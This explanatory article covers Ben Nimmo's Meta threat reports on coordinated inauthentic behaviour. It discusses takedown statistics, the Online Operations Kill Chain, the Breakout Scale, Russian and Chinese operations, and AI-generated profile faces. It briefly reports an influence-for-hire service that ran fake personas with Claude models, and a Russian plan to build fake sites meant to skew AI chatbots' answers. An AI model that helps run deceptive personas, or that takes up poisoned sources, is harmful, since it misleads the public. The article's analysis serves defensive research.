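# Ben Nimmo's threat reports at Meta and their early findings on generative AI

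## Nimmo's role at Meta and what the threat reports contained

Ben Nimmo is an English investigator of influence operations, which are organized attempts to sway public debate by deceptive means. From 2021 to early 2024 he was global threat intelligence lead at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta removes networks of fake accounts from its platforms and publishes reports on them, and from April 2022 to November 2023 Nimmo's name came first on most of those reports. They cover the years in which AI-made profile photos became common and ChatGPT reached the public, so they are also an early record of how covert operators used generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video).

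Nimmo came to this work through languages and news. In a Washington Post profile from the autumn of 2024, *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*, Cat Zakrzewski describes him as a medievalist by training who reported from the Baltic states for a German news agency. He became a NATO press officer in 2011 and turned to influence operations full time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He then helped found the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Ben Nimmo*, dates his years there to 2016–2019.

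Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, then hired Nimmo as its first director of investigations. Graphika's announcement has no date, but Zakrzewski writes that he was publishing for the company in 2019. She writes that he moved to Facebook in February 2021, some months before the company took the name Meta, and to OpenAI in February 2024. OpenAI has since introduced him at a public event as principal investigator on its intelligence and investigations team. Outside researchers work mostly from public posts and websites, but at Facebook he could also examine the technical traces that accounts leave behind.

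### What Meta counts as an offense

Nimmo's team mainly hunted what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues, 2023) defined it as a joint effort to "manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" that relies centrally on fake accounts, which the people involved use to mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. The definition doesn't depend on whether the posts are true, so a group that uses fake accounts to post accurate news can be engaged in CIB. A political party that posts large numbers of falsehoods on Facebook under its own name is not, though it may break other rules.

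A case from the same report shows why Meta judges behavior and not content. Meta had removed 4,789 Facebook accounts, run from China, that posed as Americans. The accounts copied posts that real US politicians, both Democrats and Republicans, had written on X. Sometimes the operators left in the "RT" that marks a repost there. A rule based on content would have had to either allow the fake accounts or catch the politicians too. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that content alone cannot settle whether an account belongs to an operation, and that wrongly labeling someone a bot can quash real debate. Judging behavior also spares Meta from deciding whose politics are acceptable.

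Meta still has to decide what "coordinated" and "inauthentic" mean. The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in Slate in 2020 that the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" is vaguer than it sounds. Campaigners and fan clubs coordinate all the time, many people are not fully candid online, and platforms decide when the combination becomes an offense. Meta's definition partly answers the objection because it centers on fake accounts, and whether an account is fake is at least a question of fact. But the definition doesn't specify how central the fake accounts must be or what makes a goal strategic.

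### From monthly bulletins to quarterly reports

Facebook published its first disclosure of this kind in September 2017, and for more than two years it announced takedowns (removals of whole networks) as they happened. According to Meta's list of its disclosures, the first monthly roundup came out in March 2020 and covered February. Nimmo joined while the roundups were monthly.

In December 2021 Meta published *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*. The quarterly reports of the same name began later. Gleicher (2021) presented this one as an end-of-year report on six networks. Four were CIB operations, from China, Palestine, Poland and Belarus. A fifth network, in Italy and France, had engaged in brigading (ganging up to harass or silence people), and the sixth, in Vietnam, had filed mass complaints against other users. A catalogue entry hosted by Hack Liberty credits the report to Nathaniel Gleicher,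 Nimmo, David Agranovich and Mike Dvilyanski, in that order.

The monthly reports continued for three more issues. In January 2022, Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) put the 2021 total at 52 networks from more than 30 countries, and Meta promised changes to the format. The quarterly series began that April with *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022*, which Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) described as a pilot.

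The threat reports soon covered far more than CIB. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022), published in August, described two hacking groups that spied on targets in South Asia, a brigading network in India, a mass-reporting network in Indonesia, and groups in Greece, India and South Africa that worked together to break Meta's rules. Meta had also taken down tens of thousands of accounts, Pages and Groups under a separate policy against artificially inflated distribution. Only three of the networks in the report were CIB operations, and one of them, a troll farm in St. Petersburg, got a detailed study of its own. The November 2023 report appears to be the last with Nimmo's name on it. The next came out in February 2024, the month he started at OpenAI.

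### What an entry contains, and who signed it

In each entry on a CIB network, Meta names the country of origin and the target audience, describes what the accounts did, explains how its staff found the network, and reports what it removed and how many followers the network had, if any. One entry from November 2023 covers a Russian network that targeted English speakers worldwide with two invented media brands. Meta removed six Facebook accounts, one Page and three Instagram accounts. About 1,000 accounts followed the Page, and about 1,000 followed the Instagram accounts. Meta discovered the network through an internal investigation and found links to employees of RT, the Russian state-controlled broadcaster.

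When operators bought advertising, Meta gives the amount spent and the currencies used. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) is from after Nimmo's time there but includes the same kinds of detail. It describes a network of 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages and two Groups that targeted several African countries and was probably working for people in Russia. About 621,400 accounts followed the Pages, and the network spent around $107,300 on ads, mostly in US dollars, South African rand and Nigerian naira. Meta's staff found the network themselves, with help from published work by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference.

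Many reports also have an appendix of threat indicators, such as web domains and account names. People without access to Meta's data can search for these, which makes them the part of a report that outsiders can check.

Nimmo wrote with colleagues. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022), the full version of the August 2022 report, has five authors: Nimmo; Agranovich, who directed threat disruption; Dvilyanski, who led investigations of cyber espionage; Gleicher, who headed security policy; and Margarita Franklin, a director of public affairs. Nimmo, Gleicher and Franklin (2023) signed the May 2023 *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023), from August 2023, has seven authors, including two specialists in internet domain names, because part of the report dealt with the abuse of domains. The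 cover of the November 2022 *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Meta, 2022) lists no names.

These reports state Meta's position, which Nimmo co-signed. They aren't safe evidence of his personal views, particularly the reports from August 2022 and May, August and November 2023, which Franklin, a public affairs director, also signed.

### What five years of takedowns added up to

*Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, December 2022) reported that Meta had removed more than 200 CIB networks since 2017. The networks came from 68 countries and operated in at least 42 languages. Russia was the most frequent source with 34 networks, followed by Iran with 29 and Mexico with 13. The United States was the most frequent target with 34 operations, followed by Ukraine with 20 and the United Kingdom with 16.

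Two-thirds of the networks wholly or partly targeted people in their own country, though foreign interference gets most of the public attention. The share was around 90% in Asia-Pacific, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, while more than two-thirds of the networks from Europe and from the Middle East and North Africa wholly or partly targeted people abroad. Mexico is in the top three mostly because of local politics. Many of its networks had links to marketing or PR firms, and one worked for two rivals for the same elected post.

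Commercial work of this kind also took place outside Mexico. In *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2023*, Nimmo and Gleicher (2023) attributed three of that quarter's six CIB networks to private entities, including an IT company in China, a marketing firm in the United States and a political consultancy in the Central African Republic.

These totals count networks regardless of size, and the smallest Russian one had three accounts. The totals also depend on how Meta classed each case. In the third quarter of 2023, Meta disabled a handful of Instagram accounts from Iran that posed as a conservative American news outlet. It acted under its broader policy on inauthentic behavior, and the case is not among the three new CIB networks in that quarter's report.

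The reports cover only what Meta found and chose to publish. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that the report was "not meant to reflect the entirety of our security enforcements" and that its purpose was to share notable trends. Nobody outside the company knows how many operations its staff missed. A high count for Russia may mean that Russians run more operations, that Meta looks harder for them, or both. The figures are a good guide to what Meta caught, but they don't reliably measure how common influence operations are.

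Outside experts have still valued the reports. Josh Goldstein, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote that they "make some of the strongest attributions in the field". An attribution is a judgment of who is behind an operation, and a company that can see account data is often better placed to make one than an academic is. But Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told Zakrzewski that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and so has incentives to play down the impact of what he finds. Linvill was talking about OpenAI, but the point applies equally to Nimmo's years at Meta.

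A more serious charge is that Meta was slow to act. In September 2023, The Washington Post reported that Facebook investigators had traced a network of fake accounts posting about Kashmir to an Indian army unit, but that objections from executives in the company's Delhi office delayed the network's removal for about a year. Such a delay would violate Meta's stated policy of acting on behavior no matter who is responsible.

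Meta's published reports make it hard to argue that the company shielded governments as a rule. By the end of 2022, it had reported on government agencies that targeted their own populations in Malaysia, Nicaragua, Thailand and Uganda. Nimmo and Gleicher, in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*, added networks linked to governments or ruling parties in Serbia, Cuba and Bolivia. But the entries record only that Meta removed a network, not when investigators first identified it, so a reader cannot tell whether the Indian delay was an exception.

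### The series after Nimmo

Meta published threat reports quarterly until May 2025. That August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the next threat report would be delayed while the company changed its format. The new version appeared in December 2025 and covered two quarters. In it, Meta said that it would now publish threat reports twice a year to make room for deeper analysis. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the half-yearly schedule for the company's transparency reports to regulation, particularly the timetable of the European Union's Digital Services Act.

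The scope of the reports has also widened again. Meta's March *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covered drug cartels and "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Meta's August *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) treated CIB as one of five subjects, alongside scams, AI security, terrorist organizations and firms that sell surveillance. Its label, "second half", refers to the date of publication, and most of the work in it dates from the first half of 2026. The covers of the December 2025 and August 2026 reports list no authors. Meta still keeps the running totals, so readers can compare them with the ones Nimmo and Agranovich published.

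| CIB networks since 2017 | Nimmo and Agranovich, December 2022 | Meta, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries of origin | 68 | 81 |
| Countries targeted | more than 100 | at least 135 |
| Networks from Russia | 34 | 53 |
| Networks from Iran | 29 | 41 |
| Third most frequent source | Mexico (13) | China (14) |
| Most targeted countries | United States, Ukraine, United Kingdom | United States, Ukraine, France |

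Meta also changed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Since December 2025, the term has meant coordinated networks of "Meta assets" (accounts, Pages and Groups) that work together to mislead people using false identities. Meta removed the references to public debate and a strategic goal, as well as the requirement that fake accounts be central to the operation.

The African network with the $107,300 in ads suggests why the old wording had become awkward. Local freelancers ran it, many of them apparently through their own authentic accounts and without knowing who the client was. Meta said it removed the network because they tried to get around its checks on political ads and used fake accounts to come back after the first removals. Under the 2023 definition, Meta would have had to argue that those fake accounts were central to the operation. The new definition doesn't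 require that argument, but it leaves Meta more discretion than the wording douek found too vague.

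## How networks were traced and their reach measured

When Meta's investigators found a suspicious cluster of accounts, they had to show that the accounts belonged together and then judge whether they were reaching an audience. Nimmo developed a method for each task. The Online Operations Kill Chain, which he published with Meta security engineer Eric Hutchins in March 2023, breaks an operation into steps. The Breakout Scale, which he published in 2020, shortly before he joined Meta, rates how far an operation spreads.

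### The Online Operations Kill Chain

A kill chain is a model of the steps an attacker has to complete, and a defender who blocks one step can disrupt the later ones. Hutchins co-wrote a well-known version for hacking while at Lockheed Martin in 2011. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) extended the idea to scams, harassment, influence operations and most other abuses in which people target people online. Older models each dealt with one kind of threat, but real operations combine different kinds. The operation known as Ghostwriter, for example, broke into accounts and then used them to post false stories.

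Their chain has ten phases, and few operations go through all of them. The table applies the chain to the 4,789 Facebook accounts from China that posed as Americans, using the appendix to Meta's November 2023 report.

| Phase | What operators do | The 4,789-account network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Get accounts, email addresses, web domains or offices | 4,789 Facebook accounts, plus accounts on X |
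| 2. Disguising assets | Make them look genuine | Copied profile pictures; the same names and pictures on Facebook and X |
| 3. Gathering information | Research targets or trending topics | Nothing listed |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | Assign work, train recruits, automate posts | Nothing listed |
| 5. Testing platform defenses | Post variations to see which ones get caught | Nothing listed |
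| 6. Evading detection | Keep sidestepping defenses, for instance by misspelling key words | Text copied from real Americans; proxy IP addresses in the US |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Post without trying to reach anyone in particular | Fake accounts amplifying content on Facebook and X |
| 8. Targeted engagement | Use ads, hashtags, emails or replies to reach chosen people | Nothing listed |
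| 9. Compromising assets | Take over other people's accounts or data | Nothing listed |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Survive a takedown | New accounts to replace disabled ones |

Somebody must have planned the work of 4,789 accounts, but the planning row is empty because analysts record in the chain only what they can observe or demonstrate with high confidence. The empty row for targeted engagement is stronger evidence that the activity was absent, because Meta can see ads and hashtags on its own apps. The accounts befriended people around the world, but few of them in the United States.

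Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins start earlier, since anyone who wants to study targets on social media probably needs an account first. Breaking the chain early stops an operation before it reaches anyone. In their hypothetical example, an operation registers accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them computer-generated faces and then spams links to state media. A platform that waits for the links can only remove posts that are already up, but if it learns to spot the combination of email provider and face, it can catch the next accounts before they post. Early signs may also recur across different kinds of abuse; if spies and spammers use the same face generator, for example, one detector works against both.

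Nimmo and Hutchins argue this from logic and don't measure how much harm early detection prevents. Relying on an early sign alone can also point to the wrong accounts, because many innocent people use proxies or privacy-focused email providers. By the time operators approach a specific audience, they have usually revealed a more distinctive combination of habits, so the later phases are more useful for identifying the operation, even though more of the damage has been done.

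### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, set out to rate operations in real time from evidence that other people could check. The scale has six categories:

- **Category One:** the operation stays within one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
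- **Category Four:** mainstream media amplify it outside social media.
- **Category Five:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Category Six:** it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presented the scale as a way to rate impact without measuring changes in the targets' behavior, which makes it practical, but the scale tracks spread rather than persuasion. A false story that newspapers repeat and every reader rejects would rate higher than one that convinces a hundred people in a single Facebook group.

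Meta published no Breakout rating for the 4,789 accounts, so any rating is an inference from its report. Category Two fits best because the network posted the same material on Facebook and X, and Meta removed the accounts before they gained engagement from authentic communities on its apps. The network also copied posts by members of Congress, but that doesn't put it in Category Five because none of them is known to have repeated its material. The rating would change if the posts on X had spread further, but Meta's report has no engagement figures for X.

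Even Category Two seems a little high for accounts that barely reached anyone. The scale has no category for an operation without an audience, and operators can move up from Category One to Category Two just by opening accounts on a second site.

The scale probably also rates some operations too low. An operation that uses a fake persona to befriend a few activists over several months, for example, might never rise above Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works for campaigns meant to go viral but misses those that don't need wide exposure. The paper cites an influence-for-hire service that used Anthropic's Claude models to run fake personas for clients. Anthropic reported the case in April 2025 and called for additional ways to evaluate operations that build relationships and work their way into communities.

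### How three operations came to light

In March 2022, undercover journalists from the Russian outlet Fontanka answered a job ad and found a troll farm in a St. Petersburg office building. Several hundred people there earned 45,000 rubles a month, then about $440, to comment online in support of the war in Ukraine. They had to post 200 times a day. Fontanka's story didn't mention Meta's apps, but Nimmo and colleagues used it to find 1,037 Instagram accounts and 45 Facebook accounts. They also found links to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency, the older Russian troll farm.

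The group called itself Cyber Front Z and posed as a grassroots movement. On Telegram, where its channel had more than 100,000 followers, it named politicians and celebrities for supporters to flood with comments. Paid trolls then posted comments themselves from fake accounts, probably to make it look as if the public had responded. Meta's automated systems caught more than half of the Instagram accounts soon after the trolls created them. The group once sent its followers to a Facebook fan Page for Liz Truss, then Britain's foreign secretary, that had about 30 followers and no new posts since 2018. Some trolls also posted pro-Ukraine comments, perhaps as sabotage.

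Nimmo and colleagues also counted the commenters on one post by Finland's defense minister. Of 255 accounts, almost 200 came from Ukraine and just over 20 belonged to the troll farm. A single post chosen by Meta can't represent the whole campaign, but the count is rare evidence of how paid commenters compared with real ones.

The operators of the Chinese operation Spamouflage were identifiable by their working habits. Nimmo co-wrote the Graphika report that named the operation in 2019. In August 2023 Meta announced the removal of 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts. They belonged to an operation that was active on more than 50 platforms and forums, and Meta estimated that it was the largest of its kind known at the time.

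Clusters of these accounts, run from different parts of China, posted in bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, and paused for lunch and supper. Operators hundreds of miles apart went online through the same proxy servers, often ones in the United States. Hundreds of accounts on different sites posted identical comments in the first person, as if from experience. Occasionally a comment included a serial number, as if someone had pasted it from a numbered list.

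These habits together are hard to explain without central direction, although many people post from an office or use proxies. Meta concluded that the operators received their internet access and content from a central source. It also found links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Outsiders can check the repeated comments, but they have to rely largely on Meta's word for the link to law enforcement.

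The people behind Doppelganger have kept operating despite years of takedowns. They cloned the websites of European news outlets, filled the copies with articles against Ukraine and promoted the links through fake accounts. German journalists exposed part of the operation, and in September 2022 Meta reported removing 1,633 accounts, 703 Pages, one Group and 29 Instagram accounts. That December, Meta (2022) attributed the operation to two Russian companies, the IT firm Structura National Technologies and the marketing and political consulting firm Social Design Agency. The European Union sanctioned both in 2023, and the US Treasury did in 2024.

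After that, Meta mostly tracked and blocked the operation's web domains. At first the operators linked straight to their cloned sites. When Meta blocked those, they registered backup domains, often with misspelled names, that redirected readers to the clones. By the end of 2022 they were routing people through domains they had probably hijacked, including one about power washers. Meta had blocked more than 2,000 of the operation's domains by August 2023.

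By late 2024 the operators had stopped posting links on Meta's apps and were trying to run ads that contained only a picture and a few words, which Meta called "memes to nowhere". In terms of the kill chain, Meta had stopped the operators from using Facebook to send people to the cloned sites, but the sites stayed online and the operators promoted them elsewhere.

In late January 2026, Doppelganger went quiet on Meta's apps for more than a month. It returned in March with attacks on Hungary's Tisza party ahead of the country's election. In late May, its operators resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel, previously a regular target. Meta now describes Doppelganger as one of several campaigns by the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019. ANO Dialog's other campaigns targeted Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, as well as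 Moldova, Ukraine, the United States and several African countries.

*One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the commercial threat-intelligence firm Alethea, describes a wave of Doppelganger activity on X in October 2026. More than 1,000 fake accounts pushed the posts of some 50 personas into unrelated conversations, producing an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days. They targeted the US midterms, France's 2027 presidential race and Israel's election. So the operators had dropped Israel as a target on Meta's apps but not on X, which Meta's reports alone would not have shown.

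The Social Design Agency's plans also extend beyond social media. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans for a network of Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence search results and AI chatbots' answers.

The persistence of these operations doesn't prove that they work, because firms for hire have reason to continue as long as clients pay them, as Meta pointed out in August 2023. Alethea found that individual posts in the October wave drew little authentic engagement, despite the huge number of quote-posts. Meta also noted that such firms have reason to exaggerate their results. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, an investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider (Lyndell, 2026), quotes the operators' claim that "Our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens". Such a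 claim by a contractor about its own success is weak evidence, even if the client believes it.

### Did most networks fail to find an audience?

In November 2023, Meta acknowledged that a few operations had built sizable followings but wrote that "many more have failed to reach any kind of audience at all". Meta publishes follower counts for most networks, but its August 2023 report shows that these counts are a poor test of that claim.

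| Network in the August 2023 report | Page followers | Ad spending | What Meta reported about the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamouflage | 560,000 | at least $3,500 | Probably fake followers acquired with the Pages |
| Türkiye and Iran | 11,000 | $670 | Removed before it built one |
| Türkiye, linked to people at Turkuaz Gazetesi | 1.9 million | $21,000 | No assessment |
| Türkiye, linked to four social media agencies | 1.3 million | $667,000 | No assessment |

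Spamouflage's 560,000 followers support Meta's claim. Its operators seem to have bought Pages from spammers, along with followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, countries the operation wasn't targeting. One Page switched abruptly from lingerie ads in Chinese to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan. A network from Ghana that Meta described in February 2025 targeted Ghanaians, but the vast majority of its 880,000 Instagram followers were outside Ghana.

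The follower counts of the two large Turkish networks are harder to dismiss. Both networks promoted Türkiye's governing party, the AKP, to Turkish audiences, and Meta removed both before the country's elections. Meta didn't report that their followers were fake, or that it had caught the networks before they built an audience, as it did for the smaller network from Türkiye and Iran. Some of the followers may still have been worthless. The Turkuaz Gazetesi network also had about a million Group members, but some of its Groups appeared to have come from other owners, so people may have joined them for other reasons.

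The $667,000 spent on ads is the best evidence that the agencies' network reached real people. It is about 190 times the ad spending Meta could trace to Spamouflage. Advertisers pay Facebook to show posts to people who don't already follow them, so this much advertising very likely reached more than a handful of people. Meta didn't publish how many people saw the ads or whether the ads changed anyone's mind.

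These were domestic operations, whose operators knew the language and could draw on existing supporters. The same was true of a troll farm with links to the Royal Malaysia Police, which had about 427,000 Page followers when Nimmo and colleagues reported on it in August 2022. Spamouflage and Doppelganger had to win over foreigners, and they made clumsy mistakes. These few domestic cases suggest, though they can't establish, that the claim that influence operations fail holds better for foreign interference than for domestic manipulation.

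Early takedowns further complicate the test because nobody can know whether a network removed before it gained engagement would have found an audience. Meta also uses "audience" narrowly. It reported removing a network linked to the Israeli PR firm Mind Force before the network could build its audiences, although about 224,000 accounts followed the network's Pages. The operators had apparently bought likes, so Meta may well be right, but the published numbers don't separate real followers from fake ones.

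The claim is probably correct as a count of networks. But influence operations as a whole could still have reached many people, because one network can have a large domestic following even if dozens of others reached nobody.

### What outsiders can check

Wanless (2020) warned in *On Disinformation* that the impact of influence operations is hard to evaluate precisely and that current understanding relies largely on data from social media companies. For Facebook, Meta holds the records that matter most, which show who saw a post, where they were, and whether the accounts that liked it were real.

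Outsiders can apply the upper half of the Breakout Scale without those records, because anyone can find out whether a newspaper repeated a false story, a politician shared it or a government responded. In the lower half, they can count visible posts and reactions, as Alethea did on X, but they can't reliably tell real users from paid ones. Meta sometimes gives researchers more information. In 2022 it shared information about a network linked to individuals associated with the US military, and Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published their own findings on it.

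The frameworks also have ties to the company. Facebook helped fund the Carnegie program that published the kill chain and gave general support to Brookings, which published the Breakout Scale. Both institutions deny that donors influence their findings, and an analyst can use either framework without accepting Meta's conclusions.

Published threat indicators let outsiders do some of the tracing. Meta arranges them by kill-chain phase and posts them in a machine-readable form, and by February 2025 it had released more than 6,000 for Doppelganger. Researchers can look up when a domain was registered and find related sites. Even the short list in the November 2023 report contains signs that the operation set up sites in batches. Eight of its own-brand sites, aimed at Americans and Germans, date from February 23, 2023, and seven more, all aimed at the French, date from the next day.

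Indicators are less useful for tracing activity inside Facebook. For the network of 4,789 Facebook accounts that posed as Americans, the appendix gives the number of accounts but doesn't identify them, and it names only a sample of about 70 accounts on X. Meta also cautions that sharing an operation's links doesn't make someone part of it. A researcher can use the indicators to confirm that a cloned news site existed and follow it to other platforms, but not to find out how many people on Facebook read it.

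## AI-generated profile faces in fake-account networks

From 2019 on, operators of fake accounts increasingly used profile pictures of people who don't exist, made with generative adversarial networks (GANs). They were doing this almost three years before ChatGPT came out. The Online Operations Kill Chain classifies it as a way of disguising assets. Anyone can look at a profile picture, though few people outside Facebook can see its account data.

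### How a GAN makes a face

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from a collection of real photos. Training repeats three steps:

1. The generator makes a batch of images from new random numbers.
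2. The training program feeds the discriminator those images and a batch of real photos, then adjusts it so that real photos score closer to 1 and generated images closer to 0.
3. The program adjusts the generator so that its next images score higher.

D(x) is the discriminator's score for a real photo x, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from random numbers z. Step 2 raises the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), and step 3 lowers it. An early face might be an obvious smudge and score 0.01. The scores rise as the generator improves, and in the ideal case the discriminator eventually gives every image 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

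The generator never receives a real photo. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the method, explains that the generator learns only through the discriminator. The face it produces is therefore normally a new image with no original photo.

By 2019 nobody had to train a GAN to get such a face. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes how ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, which opened that year, gave visitors a new face each time they reloaded the page. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which Nimmo helped found.)

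A stolen photo can expose a fake account, because a reverse-image search may find the original or the person pictured may complain. In the NPR story *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*, Bond (2022) reported Nimmo's guess at why operators preferred AI-generated faces. He said they had probably reasoned that "there's nobody who's going to complain about it" and that investigators couldn't find the picture in the usual way.

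### The network of December 2019

On December 20, 2019, Facebook announced that it had removed 610 accounts, 89 Pages, 156 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts run from Vietnam and the United States. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (Gleicher, 2019) linked them to Epoch Media Group, a US media organization, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. The network promoted an outlet called The BL ("Beauty of Life") and spent up to $9.5 million on ads. About 55 million accounts, most of them outside the United States, followed its Pages. Some of the fake accounts had AI-generated photos and posed as Americans to join Groups and post The BL's material.

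Researchers at Graphika and DFRLab had early access to part of the network, which they named "Fake Face Swarm" in their joint report, *#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib et al., 2019). They found dozens of AI-generated faces and called this the first large-scale use that they knew of (DFRLab, 2019). They also found accounts created in batches a few minutes apart, and accounts that posted through an automation tool. Other fake accounts used photos from elsewhere online, sometimes of a person whose sex didn't match the account's name.

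Nimmo, the report's first-listed author, was still at Graphika, not Facebook. Snopes (2019) had already exposed the network, identifying hundreds of its fake accounts in November and publicly challenging Facebook on December 13 to explain why it hadn't acted. The joint report documented the faces and gave outside support to Facebook's finding of coordination. According to East Idaho News' *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*, the researchers couldn't establish whether the operators had used a public website or generated the pictures themselves.

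### What "more than two-thirds" counts

When Facebook removed a Chinese network in September 2020, Graphika found 12 profile pictures that it suspected were AI-generated and said the tactic had "exploded in the last year", according to The Next Web (2020). That December, Facebook removed 663 accounts and 388 Instagram profiles from Argentina. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* (2021) reported that some had AI-generated faces and some had stock photos.

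In December 2022, Nimmo and Agranovich reported that more than two-thirds of the CIB networks Meta had disrupted between January and November of that year included accounts with profile pictures that a GAN had probably made.

This is a share of networks, and it's easy to misread as a share of accounts. Suppose Meta had removed four networks:

| Hypothetical network | Accounts | Accounts with GAN faces |
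|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 2 |
| D | 260 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 10 |

Three of the four networks, or 75%, include GAN faces, but only 0.5% of the accounts have one. If every account in networks A, B and C had a GAN face, the share of accounts would rise to 87%, but the share of networks would still be 75%. Nimmo and Agranovich didn't say how many accounts had such faces, so their finding is consistent with either case.

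The figure may also overstate how common the tactic was. If fake faces make a network easier to find, they will be more common among the networks Meta removed than among those it missed.

### Recognizing the faces

GAN faces often had visible flaws, such as an earring on only one ear, glasses that blended into the cheek, or a collar that made no sense as clothing. The most reliable sign was the position of the eyes, though this was harder to notice in a single picture. The common face generators were trained on portraits cropped to line up the eyes, and they reproduced that layout. When an investigator laid several of their faces on top of one another, the eyes fell in the same place.

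Researchers used this test on the network that Meta linked in 2022 to individuals associated with the US military. Meta had removed 39 Facebook accounts, 16 Pages, two Groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The operators posed as locals in countries such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Kazakhstan, praised cooperation with the United States and criticized Russia, China and Iran. Some accounts had photos that were probably GAN-made. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) overlaid the profile picture of one persona, aimed at Afghans, on two GAN faces from outside the network and found that the eyes lined up.

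Graphika's *Portrait Mode* describes a more elaborate picture, in which the operators had put a probable GAN face on a body from a 2012 blog post about business clothes, in front of a photo from the University of Baghdad. They had moved and resized the face, which made the eye test less effective. Graphika's analysts had to crop the picture to center the face before it lined up with four random GAN faces. But the body and background came from stolen photos, and reverse-image searches found both, which is the kind of detection a GAN face is supposed to prevent.

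Convincing personas didn't bring the operators an audience either. The average tweet in the data Twitter shared with the researchers got 0.49 likes. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote *Unheard Voice*, later traced seven newer websites that appear to continue the Pentagon's earlier online campaigns. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) found that these sites seem to rely on paid advertising instead of fake personas. Posts by their main X accounts got more than 67 million views.

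### Did the faces protect the networks?

Nimmo and Agranovich thought operators might be using GAN faces to evade outside investigators, who often rely on reverse-image searches. They wrote that the faces didn't help anyone evade Meta's enforcement, because its investigators look at a combination of behavioral signals.

The military-linked network offers two examples of such signals, neither of which a more convincing photo would have hidden. Its operators posted mainly during business hours on the US East Coast, whatever country they claimed to live in. In several groups of accounts, nearly all posts went out in the first second of a minute.

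The post Nimmo co-signed said that the faces gave no protection from Meta. In the NPR interview, he went further and suggested that they could make detection more likely. He told Bond that people start to spot these pictures after looking at 200 or 300 of them. He said that operators who thought they had found a way to hide were, to a trained investigator, "actually throwing up another signal" that an account deserved a closer look.

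The second claim is plausible for GAN faces, because so many came from similar generators and shared a layout. The first is harder to test, because nobody can count the networks that escaped detection. Nimmo's argument also depends on someone examining the photos. Bond cited a study in which people had only a 50% chance of telling a generated face from a real one, so a GAN face could still fool the users an operator wanted to reach.

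### Fake faces on LinkedIn and Twitter

Outside researchers found the same kind of faces in less political work. *This salesperson does not exist* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2022), a Stanford study, began after one of the researchers received a LinkedIn sales pitch in December 2021 from "Keenan Ramsey", who supposedly worked for the communications company RingCentral. Ramsey's profile photo showed one earring, perfectly centered eyes and hair that faded into the background. Starting from that profile, the researchers followed LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" suggestions, searched company staff lists, and looked for firms that advertised AI-generated avatars. They documented 1,003 accounts, which together listed at least 63 supposed employers.

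Goldstein and DiResta then had Sensity, a company with software for detecting GAN images, check 975 of the pictures. The software rated 968 of them more than 90% likely to be GAN-made. Because the two researchers had picked the accounts by eye, this mostly confirms that they were good at recognizing such faces, and it can't show how many they missed. The accounts existed to find customers, and some belonged to outside marketing firms, so a fake face is evidence of a fake account but not of a political operation.

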